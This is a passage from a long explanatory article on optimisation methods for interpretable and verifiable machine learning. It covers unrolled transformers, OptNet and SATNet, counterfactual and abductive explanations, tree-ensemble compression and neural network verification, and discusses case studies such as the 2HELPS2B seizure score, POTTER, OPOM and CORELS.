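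The objective may still be useful. Among trained networks of one width, it predicted the gap between training and validation loss better overall than the 22 other measures tested. Adding it to the training loss raised the standard version's accuracy by 0.12 points.

Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, report that trained unrolled transformers generally do not descend steadily, because nothing forces the learned weights to meet the conditions for descent. They add that requirement as a constraint on training:

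average loss after a layer ≤ (1 − α) × average loss after the previous layer

Each layer must reduce the loss by at least a fraction α. If α is 0.1 and the loss after one layer is 2.0, it must be at most 1.8 after the next layer and 1.62 after the third. Training adds a penalty for each violated constraint and raises it until the constraint is met. In an ordinary 24-layer language model that classified film reviews, the loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at the 19th. With the constraints, the loss fell smoothly, and accuracy dropped less when the researchers added noise to the input. The guarantee is approximate and applies to averages, so the loss can still rise for an individual review.

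*PRISM* (2026) derives another white-box transformer from coding rates, with separate subspaces for signal and noise, and describes it as interpretable by design. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) studies how to make the training objective consistent with the one from which the layers are derived, since the two differ in CRATE. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) examines how little the coding objective guarantees when new data differ from the training data.

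### Layers that solve a whole problem

A layer can also solve an optimisation problem completely. In OptNet, which Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter introduced in 2017, a layer's output is the solution of a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Training adjusts the numbers in that problem.

A layer with one input x could, for example, return the number closest to x that does not exceed a limit t. If the training examples pair inputs 1, 3 and 5 with outputs 1, 2 and 2, gradient training can learn that t is 2. When x is above the limit, raising t slightly raises the output by the same amount, so the gradient shows which way to move t. For larger problems, Amos and Kolter's OptNet layer computes the gradients from the equations that every optimal solution satisfies. It learned to solve 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles from examples, without being given the rules.

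SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, does the same with a relaxed version of MaxSAT. It learns a table of numbers that represents logical conditions. It solved 98.3% of new 9-by-9 Sudoku puzzles. Wang and colleagues then connected it to an image recogniser and trained both together on puzzles with handwritten digits. The combined system solved 63.2% of new puzzles, and many readers took this as evidence that it had learned from solved puzzles alone to recognise digits and reason about them.

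In 2020 Oscar Chang and colleagues showed that the training labels had included the digit in every picture the image recogniser saw. The labels contained the complete solution to each puzzle, including the cells already filled in at the start, and for those cells the correct output is the digit in the picture. When they removed the labels for those cells, the system solved none of the test puzzles. In 2021 Sever Topan and colleagues overcame the problem by first training the recogniser to group similar pictures without labels.

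### What the learned weights represent

A reader commenting on the post *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes* hoped that CRATE would let people reason mathematically about what trained models are doing. The reader suggested that the models would no longer be inscrutable if their layers optimised a known quantity.

Knowing a layer's objective does not reveal what its learned weights represent. CRATE has the same objective whether it classifies dogs or X-rays, and the two networks differ in their learned subspaces and dictionaries. The derivation shows that a set of weights defines a subspace for compressing tokens, but not whether that subspace responds to a tumour or to a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray.

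The same problem arises in SATNet. If the recogniser consistently read pictures of a 3 as 7 and pictures of a 7 as 3, the layer could solve puzzles just as well, because the rules of Sudoku do not depend on which symbol is which. Only the labels connect a symbol to a digit. A Boolean rule network avoids this problem when its inputs have clear names, because each weight records whether a named condition belongs to a rule.

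CRATE's structure might make its weights easier to study than those of an ordinary transformer. Yang and colleagues tested whether CRATE, trained only on classification, has internal features that outline the objects in photographs. On a scale from 0 to 100, CRATE scored 1.0, the largest CRATE-α model 1.4 and ViT 0.4. Both CRATE models scored higher than ViT, but all three scores are very low. Features that outline an object also may not show why the network classified it as it did.

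## Proofs about models that are already trained

Once a model is trained, its parameters are fixed, so a solver can treat them as constants and search over inputs instead. Many questions about the model then become optimisation problems. This works however the parameters were found, even for networks whose training came with no proof. Proofs obtained this way can cover every input the model could receive, or every input in a stated region, whereas a proof of optimality covers only the training records.

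### The smallest change that alters a decision

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a person's features that would lead the model to a different decision. If the person can actually make the change, it gives her recourse. To find one, a solver has to

minimise the cost of the changes

subject to: the model gives the desired outcome for the changed features, and the person can make the changes

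For linear models, Ustun and colleagues write this as an integer program in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018). They list the possible changes to each feature, and fix the change at zero for features that nobody can alter. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if

2 × savings (in thousands of dollars) + 3 × years in job − 4 × credit cards ≥ 10

An applicant with $3,000, two years in her job and two cards scores 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. Suppose saving another $1,000 takes 2 units of effort and closing a card takes 3. Saving $3,000 more would take 6 units, as would closing both cards. Closing one card and saving $1,000 more takes only 5, and the solver proves that no option requiring less effort works.

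Now suppose that she cannot close either card and can save at most $2,000 more. Her score cannot exceed 8, so the solver proves that she has no recourse. A search that failed to find a change would not prove this. An auditor can run the program for every applicant to count how many have no recourse under the lender's model.

Ensembles of trees are harder because each tree's vote jumps when a feature crosses a threshold. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) handles them with a mixed-integer program called OCEAN. In each tree, one unit of flow runs from the top to the leaf that the changed applicant would reach. Her new features must agree with every split on the way, and the desired outcome must receive the highest total vote from the leaves reached. OCEAN needs one 0-or-1 variable for each level of each tree, to send the flow left or right.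 For 100 trees of depth five, that makes 500 variables, compared with 3,100 for one at every branching point.

Suppose an ensemble of three trees needs two votes to approve an applicant. One tree votes yes if income is at least $45,000, another if debt is at most $10,000, and the third if income is at least $60,000. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $12,000 could be approved by earning $5,000 more and repaying $2,000. A gradient search has to use a smoothed version of the votes. If the smoothed votes respond more strongly to income than to debt, the search may raise her income to $60,000 instead. If she cannot earn more than $50,000, the search may stop there with one vote and return no answer, although a feasible one exists. Vidal and Ferry report that gradient-based methods can "spectacularly overshoot the necessary changes" or miss a counterfactual altogether.

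Without further constraints, the smallest change a solver finds can be useless as advice, such as that a 20-year-old acquire 15 years of work experience. To avoid this, OCEAN rules out counterfactuals that look like outliers. It identifies them with an isolation forest, a set of randomly split trees in which unusual records reach a leaf after few splits.

Advice to make only the smallest necessary change is also fragile. If an applicant raises her income to exactly $45,000 but the lender retrains the model and the threshold moves to $46,000, she will fall short. Some newer methods therefore compute a slightly larger change that will probably still be enough after retraining.

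Solving time depends on the ensemble and the solver. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares several kinds of exact solver on ten data sets. Vidal and Ferry conclude from this work that constraint programming is the most versatile, while MaxSAT is best when each tree casts one whole vote. They also describe a 2026 method that indexes the ensemble in advance and then answers each applicant's query within milliseconds.

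### The features that are enough to fix a decision

An applicant may instead want to know which facts about her determined the model's prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of her feature values that guarantees the same prediction whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any one value would break the guarantee.

One of the tied trees for the eight records splits on a, then on b where a = 0 and on c where a = 1. For a person with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1, it predicts 1. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which tries to remove the features one at a time:

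1. Free a. With b = 1 and c = 1, the tree predicts 1 for either value of a, so a can go.
2. Free b as well. With a = 0 and b = 0 the tree predicts 0, so b has to stay.
3. Free c as well. With a = 1 and c = 0 the tree predicts 0, so c has to stay.

The explanation is b = 1 and c = 1. Starting with b instead would give a = 1 and c = 1, which is equally valid. The procedure needs only one check per feature, but it does not always find the explanation with the fewest features, which is harder to find.

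Shapley values, the best-known importance scores, instead measure how much fixing a feature changes the expected prediction, averaged over all possible orders of fixing the features. The table gives these values for the same person and tree, assuming that all eight combinations of a, b and c are equally likely.

| Feature | Shapley value | Abductive explanations that include it |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | a = 1 and c = 1 |
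| b | 0.125 | b = 1 and c = 1 |
| c | 0.375 | Both |

Feature a scores zero because fixing it raises the expected prediction in some orders and lowers it by the same amount in others. The tree tests a first, and a and c together guarantee the prediction, but a reader could easily conclude from the zero that a is irrelevant. The scores also don't show which combinations of features are sufficient, though they show more directly than the two explanations that c matters most. They depend on what one assumes about the features left free, and Vidal and Ferry warn that this choice can change them substantially.

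For a neural network, each check asks whether any values of the freed features could change the prediction. This is NP-complete, and a photograph needs a check for every pixel. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time by building a much smaller network whose sufficient explanations are also sufficient for the original. These explanations may contain more features than necessary, so the method gradually enlarges the small network to shorten them. *FAME* (2026) can also produce explanations that are longer than necessary, but it computes a limit on how far they are from minimal. It reports the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images, where exact methods are intractable.

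The guarantee covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur, such as a pregnant man. This can make explanations longer, because a proved explanation might have to list facts that make no difference for any real applicant. A list of 300 pixels that fix the label "dog" would be correct but would not give a person much idea of what the network responded to.

### A smaller model with the same predictions

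Boosted ensembles often contain hundreds of trees, and many of them may be unnecessary. In *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024), Emine and colleagues remove trees and adjust the votes of the rest without changing a single prediction. They

minimise the sum of the trees' weights

subject to: for every possible input, the original prediction still wins by at least 1

Minimising the sum tends to push many weights to zero, as the lasso does. There are too many possible inputs to list, so the method uses cutting planes, starting with constraints for a few inputs and adding others only when needed.

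Suppose three trees each test one feature, a, b or c, and vote for its value with weights of 3, 1 and 1 respectively. Together, the trees for b and c can never outvote the tree for a, and the method can detect this.

| Round | Input added | New constraint | Weights chosen for a, b and c | Input where the models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 1, b = 1, c = 1 | Sum of all three weights ≥ 1 | 0, 1, 0 | a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 |
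| 2 | a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 | Weight of a − weight of b − weight of c ≥ 1 | 1, 0, 0 | None |

In each round, a solver looks for an input on which the smaller ensemble and the original disagree. When it proves that none exists, the two make the same prediction on every input, so their accuracy is the same on any test set. Ordinary pruning does not guarantee this. Emine and colleagues report that boosted ensembles shrink significantly, and that an approximate search for disagreements would be faster but would lose the proof.

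In 2020, Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer showed how to use dynamic programming to turn a whole ensemble into one equivalent tree, called a "born-again tree". Even the smallest equivalent tree may be large, as *PACE* (2026) points out. If 15 trees each split once, on different features, and have equal votes, the ensemble is a simple scoring system with one point per feature, but the equivalent single tree needs 12,870 leaves.

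Work from 2026 relaxes the requirement that the models agree everywhere. *PINE* (2026) requires identical predictions only for inputs that resemble the data, because preserving agreement on rare combinations of feature values takes extra trees. Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Akkerman and colleagues that also drops the requirement for inputs on which the original ensemble had low confidence. The method can also add a new tree when it can replace several old ones. These changes allow more compression, but the guarantee may no longer cover applicants with unusual histories or close cases, who are the people most likely to dispute a decision.

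Solvers can also simplify a neural network without changing its predictions, by proving that certain units are always on or always off. Some pruning methods based on integer formulations now work on models with tens of billions of parameters, but they minimise an estimate of the added loss and can change some predictions.

### Whether a property holds for every input in a region

Neural network verification checks whether a network's outputs have a given property for every input in a given region. Typically, the property is that a classifier gives the same label to every image whose pixels differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount. The verifier searches for a counterexample and proves the property if it can show that none exists.

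A network of ReLUs fits directly into a mixed-integer program. If a unit's weighted sum s always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the constraints are

output ≥ s and output ≥ 0

output ≤ s − L × (1 − z)

output ≤ U × z

where z is 0 or 1. When z is 1, the output has to equal s, and when z is 0, it has to be zero. Vidal and Ferry put the practical limit of this approach at a few thousand units.

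Bound propagation goes further by calculating ranges layer by layer. Take the two-unit network for the eight records, max(a − b, 0) + max(b − a, 0), and suppose that a and b can be any numbers from 0 to 1. Can the prediction exceed 1? Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs at most 1, and simple interval arithmetic allows a total of 2. This ignores the fact that both units cannot be on at once. CROWN, a more careful method, replaces each unit with a straight line that is never below it, here ½ × (s + 1). The two lines add up to

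½ × (a − b + 1) + ½ × (b − a + 1) = 1

so the prediction never exceeds 1. When such bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound and examine the cases with a unit on and off separately. α,β-CROWN, which combines the two techniques on graphics processors, won the annual verification competition in 2025 and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list it first again.

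The table shows some of the networks in the 2025 competition, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Regular |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Extended |
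| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Regular |
| Generators of road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Regular |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Extended |

On the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 questions, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators have only five inputs to vary, and some questions about VGGNet16 allowed only a single pixel to change. The table lists VGGNet16 because entrants were asked about it, whether or not they could answer. The vision transformers were hard enough to verify that their designers cut them to two or three layers, and the resulting models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

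Memory is a major obstacle to verifying trained networks. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divided the work between two graphics processors. For a network with one hidden layer and about a billion weights, this cut peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. That test measured only memory, and in deeper networks the same technique required interval arithmetic in places, which loosened the bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer digit classifier and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. The bounds were still valid, but bounds that loose rarely prove anything. Another technique, which divides only the storage of the weights, left the bounds unchanged and produced a full proof for the larger CIFAR-100 classifier.

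Verifiers make mistakes too. In 2025, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, though 55 of these came from a tool whose developer describes its proofs as unsound. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but failed on another because of rounding. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the specification exactly on a fixed reference system. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that others can check.

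Proofs about large language models are much further away. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. One competition problem instead covers a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which could screen questions to a chatbot, for example to detect when a user asks whether it is human. A language model first turns each question into 30 numbers, and the verifier proves that the classifier recognises every point in a box around known paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

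### Whether to explain black boxes at all

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions whenever possible, instead of explaining black boxes. Vidal and Ferry cite her warning that a simple model trained to imitate a complex one adds another layer of opacity and may misrepresent the original. Exact methods avoid such errors because they prove that an explanation is true of the model that made the decision.

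These proofs do much less to reduce the model's opacity. In the tree that splits on a and then on b or c, suppose a records whether an applicant belongs to a protected group. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant with a = b = c = 1 that b = 1 and c = 1 guaranteed her approval. She would not learn from this that the model uses a, or that a alone decides the outcome for applicants with b = 0 and c = 1, though both facts would be obvious to anyone who saw the tree.

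Recourse explanations can also conceal what influenced a decision. If a lender marks postcode as unchangeable, no counterfactual will include a change of postcode, even where that change alone would have brought approval. This restriction makes sense when advising applicants, but it makes the lender harder to hold accountable. An auditor could lift the restriction and run the search again, but only with access to the model and a reason to suspect postcodes.

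Defenders of black boxes argue that some tasks need complex models. This argument is weak for loan data, where a seven-leaf tree did about as well as an eight-layer network, but much stronger for photographs. A proof that small changes to a photograph cannot alter its label is useful, even though the network remains unreadable.

Exact methods are also most practical for simple models, where they are least needed. Vidal and Ferry note that shallow trees and small ensembles are far easier to certify than deep networks. Exact methods are still useful for readable models, because an applicant who can see all 20 terms of a linear score may struggle to work out which changes would get her approved with the least effort. An integer program can find them for her.

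Some developers combine the two kinds of model by having a short rule list decide the cases it covers and pass the rest to a black box. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that proves the rule list optimal and lets developers control how many cases the list handles. If the list handles 70% of applicants, the other 30% still receive decisions that nobody can read, and a proved counterfactual may be the most useful explanation available to them.

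## Where these methods have been used

Rudin argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, such as those that doctors, judges and lenders make. Researchers have built optimised models for all three groups, but those for medicine have advanced furthest. The table sorts the best-documented cases. A model counts as externally validated if researchers tested it on people outside the data set used to build it.

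| Model | What it predicts | Status | Proof of optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2HELPS2B | Seizures in hospital patients | Externally validated, with some use in hospitals | Possible with its method, but the developers' paper reports no gap |
| POTTER | Death and complications after emergency surgery | Deployed as a phone app and externally validated | No |
| OPOM | Death or removal from the liver waiting list | Externally validated, but not adopted | No |
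| CORELS rule list | A new criminal charge within two years | Past data only | Yes |
| Home-equity challenge entries | Serious arrears on a loan | Past data only | Varies |

The one model with a clear certificate of optimality is also one that no court is known to have used.

### A seizure score for hospital patients

Many seizures in very ill patients show up only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording is expensive, and *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* warns that long sessions for some patients may restrict access for others. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used RiskSLIM to build a score that estimates which patients are most at risk of seizures. They used 5,427 recordings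 from three American hospitals and limited the score to six features with whole-number points.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges, which may be very short seizures | 2 |
| Any of three patterns: lateralised periodic discharges, lateralised rhythmic delta activity or bilateral independent periodic discharges | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
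| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 cycles per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |

The name 2HELPS2B is a mnemonic for these findings. The predicted risks match RiskSLIM's usual formula with 3 subtracted from the total, 1/(1 + e^−(total − 3)). A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated spikes has 2 points and a predicted risk of 27%.

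In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (2020), Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium.

| Total points | Predicted risk | Seizures in the first study | Seizures in the new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
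| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% or more | 84% | 93% |

The average calibration error, which measures how far predicted risks are from actual ones, was 2.7% in the first study and 4.0% in the second. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.819 to 0.804. Some of the researchers had helped to build the score, and one hospital supplied patients for both studies, so the second test was not fully independent.

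In the first study, integer optimisation made the risk estimates much more accurate but did not improve the ranking of patients. A logistic regression under the same limits had an AUC of 0.821, almost the same as RiskSLIM's, but its calibration error was much higher, at 8.9%. A third model, with fractional weights and 21 variables, reached an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0%. The hospitals gave up that small improvement to have a score that doctors can add up by hand.

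The score can shorten monitoring. A clinician interviewed by VJNeurology says that guidelines from 2016 recommend 24 to 48 hours of recording. In the second study, patients with a score of 0 after one hour had a 3.1% risk of a seizure over 72 hours, so Struck and colleagues consider one hour of recording enough for these patients. They recommend 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for higher scores.

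They chose these risk groups partly from early clinical experience with the score, so some doctors were already using it by then. QxMD's public online calculator, *2HELPS2B Score*, excludes patients recovering from cardiac arrest and those admitted for planned epilepsy monitoring. *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* (2020) applied the score to a narrower group. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (2025) examined whether shorter routine recordings could supply the same information where continuous monitoring is scarce. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026) relates the score to waking up and to death in hospital, although the score's developers optimised it only to predict seizures. All these studies concern how well the score predicts, and none tests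 whether patients do better when doctors use it.

RiskSLIM can prove that a score is optimal, but the 2017 paper doesn't report an optimality gap. A proof would also have been conditional on several choices the researchers made before running RiskSLIM. They merged EEG patterns into a single feature if the patterns carried a similar seizure risk and rarely occurred together, and they picked the threshold of 2 cycles per second by testing candidate thresholds separately.

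### A calculator for emergency surgery

POTTER estimates a patient's risk of death and of various complications after an emergency operation. The user answers a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question. Predicting death takes between 4 and 11 questions. *Surgical Risk Is Not Linear* (2018) reports that its developers trained it on 382,960 patients from a national American database for 2007 to 2013.

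On patients from 2014, POTTER predicted death with an AUC of 0.916, compared with 0.898 for the American College of Surgeons' calculator, 0.891 for a points-based emergency surgery score and 0.874 for the standard rating of a patient's general fitness. The developers attribute the advantage to combinations of risk factors, which a simple sum misses. However, the test data came from the same database as the training data, only a year later.

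Later studies tested POTTER on other patients. According to the American College of Surgeons' *POTTER Risk Calculator Is Accurate and User-Friendly for EGS Laparotomy Patients* (2024), Panossian and colleagues followed 361 patients who had emergency abdominal surgery at two academic hospitals. About a quarter died within 30 days. POTTER's AUC was 0.90 for death and 0.80 to 0.89 for the individual complications. *The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator* tested the tool in Brazil, and one of POTTER's developers was a co-author.

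POTTER is probably the most widely used model built with these methods. *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections*, a 2025 review, describes iPhone and Android apps that surgeons can use at the bedside to advise patients and families. The American College of Surgeons' *Surgeon Discusses Validation of POTTER in Emergency Laparotomy* (2025) calls POTTER "widely used" and reports that it has predicted outcomes better than surgeons did. It is unclear how often its estimates change a decision to operate.

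Opinions differ on how readable it is. *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* argues that it is hard to understand how the trees arrive at a score, because they have hundreds of input variables, hundreds of branching points and depths "in the range of dozens". These depths may be compatible with the maximum of 11 questions, since one answer, such as a patient's age, can settle several branching points, and the trees for some complications may be deeper than the one for death. A surgeon can follow the questions for one patient fairly easily, but checking the whole model for a bad rule requires far more reading, and the model is too large to print here.

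### Ranking patients for a liver

American hospitals have ranked most candidates for a liver transplant since 2002 by MELD, a formula based on a few laboratory results. In 2018, Bertsimas and colleagues proposed replacing it with the Optimized Prediction of Mortality (OPOM), which uses a decision tree to predict whether a candidate will die or become too ill for a transplant within three months. In a simulation of the national waiting list, ranking by OPOM led to about 418 fewer deaths a year. In a press release, MIT Sloan put the reduction at 20% and said it hoped OPOM would affect national policy.

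Lau, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Validation Of The Optimized Prediction Of Mortality (Opom) Machine Learning Model*, tested a 32-leaf version of OPOM in Toronto on 22,111 assessments of 2,376 patients without liver cancer. OPOM's AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for MELD and 0.78 for a version of MELD that includes sodium. The improvement is real, but smaller than you might expect from the simulated deaths.

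They also report that OPOM was right in 90.0% of assessments, but identified only 34.6% of those that preceded a death or removal from the list, and that 60% of its warnings were false. These figures imply that about 8.5% of assessments preceded such an outcome. Accuracy alone is misleading here, because predicting that nobody would die or leave the list would have been right about 91.5% of the time. These errors matter less for allocation, which needs a ranking rather than a yes-or-no prediction, but they would matter to a doctor who relied on the warnings.

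OPOM did not replace MELD. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* explains that a revised formula, MELD 3.0, won approval because people could verify it, apply it generally and understand it easily. The paper criticises OPOM because its complexity limits transparency and because only its developers had validated it, though the validation claim overlooks the Toronto test, which appeared as a conference abstract. Researchers routinely call OPOM's family of models interpretable, yet OPOM lost to MELD 3.0 partly because it was hard to understand.

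Other alternatives to MELD have had similar problems. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* counts 17 articles that use machine learning to prioritise patients for transplant, and finds that several had small samples or no external validation. MELD-based scoring remains central to liver allocation, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Liver Transplantation*.

### "Optimal" trees from local search

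POTTER and OPOM both use Optimal Classification Trees. That was the name of Bertsimas and Dunn's integer program, but Interpretable AI's commercial software of the same name uses local search. The software starts from a random tree, makes small changes that improve the objective, and stops when no such change helps. It repeats this from other starting trees and keeps the best result.

The eight records show how one of these searches can get stuck. Suppose it reaches the tree that splits on c, which has an objective of 0.35 at λ = 0.05. The search can try three kinds of change:

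- Replacing c with a or b raises the objective to 0.60.
- Removing the split raises it to 0.55.
- Adding one more split raises it to 0.40, because the extra leaf corrects no errors.

The search stops, although the best tree has an objective of 0.20. Another starting tree may well lead to the best one, so the software uses many starting trees. But local search never computes a lower bound, so nobody can tell from the search alone how much better the best tree would be.

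Exact solvers rarely prove trees optimal beyond depth five, so it is very unlikely that trees as deep as POTTER's, trained on nearly 400,000 patients, were proved optimal. The clinical literature does little to clarify this. *Surgical Risk Is Not Linear* explains the method's advantage by saying that it "reboots itself with each variable", which is true of any decision tree, including the ones CART grows greedily.

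The missing proof matters little to a surgeon, because POTTER's accuracy on new patients doesn't depend on it. But the name could mislead a regulator, who might reasonably take "optimal" to mean that no tree of the same size would do better. Commercial ties are another reason for independent tests. *Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk* (El Hechi, Maurer and colleagues, 2021) has nine authors, four of whom gave Interpretable AI as an affiliation.

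### Predicting new criminal charges

CORELS does provide a proof. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed it to find the rule list that minimises

(records classified wrongly ÷ N) + λ × (number of rules)

where the final "else" does not count as a rule. CORELS first lists the conditions that a rule may contain, and then builds lists one rule at a time. Several bounds let it discard most of them:

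- **Errors so far.** Later rules cannot change predictions that earlier rules have already made. The errors of the first few rules, plus the penalty for those rules, are therefore a lower bound for every list that starts with them.
- **Length.** The penalty alone cannot exceed the best objective found. If that is 0.35 and λ is 0.005, no optimal list has more than 70 rules.
- **Usefulness.** Each rule must correctly classify at least a share λ of the records, or the list would do better without it.
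- **Order.** The same conditions in a different order cover the same people. CORELS keeps only the order with the lowest bound, which for ten conditions replaces 3.6 million possibilities with one.

On the eight records, the two-rule list given earlier makes no errors and has an objective of 0.10 at λ = 0.05. Any list that begins "if c = 1, predict 1" has at least one error and one rule, so its objective is at least 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175. CORELS can discard all such lists because 0.175 is worse than 0.10.

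As with best-subset selection, CORELS spends most of its time proving that its solution is optimal. In one set of tests with λ = 0.01, it found the optimal list in 0.008 seconds on average but took 70 seconds to finish the proof.

Angelino and colleagues applied CORELS to 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, whom officials had scored with COMPAS before trial in 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. With λ at 0.005, each extra rule had to prevent about 31 errors among the 6,217 training records. A typical result was:

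1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior crimes, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior crimes, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time, averaged over ten splits of the data into training and test records. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time when the researchers counted its medium and high scores as a yes. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test sets. Predicting no for everybody would have been right about 54% of the time.

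COMPAS is a proprietary score with more than 130 questions, so matching its accuracy with a readable rule list is a strong argument against using a secret, complex model for this task. The proof of optimality adds little to that argument, because one example is enough to show that an accurate readable model exists, and CART and several other methods also matched COMPAS. If the best rule list found had been inaccurate, the proof would have been essential for showing that the cause was the form of the model and not a failure of the search.

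Some predictions also remained arbitrary despite the proof. In three of the ten divisions, the optimal list had an extra rule that predicted yes for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior crimes. A 24-year-old man with two prior crimes would therefore get a different prediction depending on which tenth of the records the researchers had set aside.

### Should courts use such predictions?

Anyone who reads the Florida list can object that it predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record, but not for every woman of that age. When Angelino and colleagues restricted CORELS to age and prior crimes, it produced a two-rule list that predicts a new charge for people with more than three prior crimes, and for people under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS, so a court that objected to using sex could drop it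 with little loss of accuracy.

None of the optimal lists used race, even when the researchers made it available. Yet both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges more often for black people than for white people, and missed new charges more often among white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this could be because black people in the data tended to be younger and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6 for white people.

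The records may be biased. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, residents will have more recorded crimes and will also be more likely to face new charges for the same behaviour. Bias then affects both the main feature and the outcome. The model can look accurate because the two agree, and neither a readable list nor a proof of optimality can correct this.

A broader objection to using such predictions at all is that about one in three is wrong, and that predicting a new charge does not show whether jail, bail or some form of help would prevent it. Angelino and colleagues accept much of this and do not advocate using these particular lists. They warn that the models are unsuitable for making policy because they are not causal and do not account for some errors being more harmful than others. They still defend risk prediction in principle, because judges cannot memorise whole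 databases and a well-used model could make decisions more consistent. Vidal and Ferry cite a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid which found that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people without expertise, so such predictions may not help judges.

Readability is more clearly useful when someone makes a clerical error. Rudin, in *Optimization of Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, cites the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. With a three-rule list, a prisoner could check the calculation himself. However, Angelino and colleagues report that officials in serious criminal cases have also miscalculated a fully transparent nine-factor score, so publishing a formula makes mistakes easier to find but does not prevent them.

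The researchers ran a similar experiment on 325,800 people whom New York police had frisked or searched on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The police found one in 3.3% of cases. One optimal list predicts a weapon if the officer reported a suspicious object or if the stop took place on transit property. Using the optimal lists, police could have found at least 40% of the weapons with searches in well under a quarter of the cases. A points-based rule by Goel and colleagues needed searches in over 30% of cases to find a comparable share. But under the transit rule, officers would search everyone they stopped on transit property on suspicion of carrying a weapon, whatever they had seen, and many people would reject it for that reason. Like the Florida list, this one has been tested on past data but is not police policy.

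### The home-equity credit challenge

The FICO loan data come from a competition on explainable machine learning that the credit-scoring company FICO held in 2018. The anonymised records describe applicants for home-equity credit, which is borrowing secured against a house. Entrants had to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments and explain their predictions.

A team from IBM Research won with models built from short rules, which it learned using column generation. FICO gave a separate award to Rudin's team for a model that scores different aspects of a credit history and then adds up the results. In the later comparison by Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, an additive model of this kind did slightly better on the same data than boosted trees and a neural network, so this task did not require a black box.

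The result is of limited use as a guide to lending. One of the most important features is an external risk estimate, which another scoring system produces. An applicant could see that a low estimate had counted against her without learning why it was low. The contest also used past records, and neither team's entry appears to have gone into routine use.

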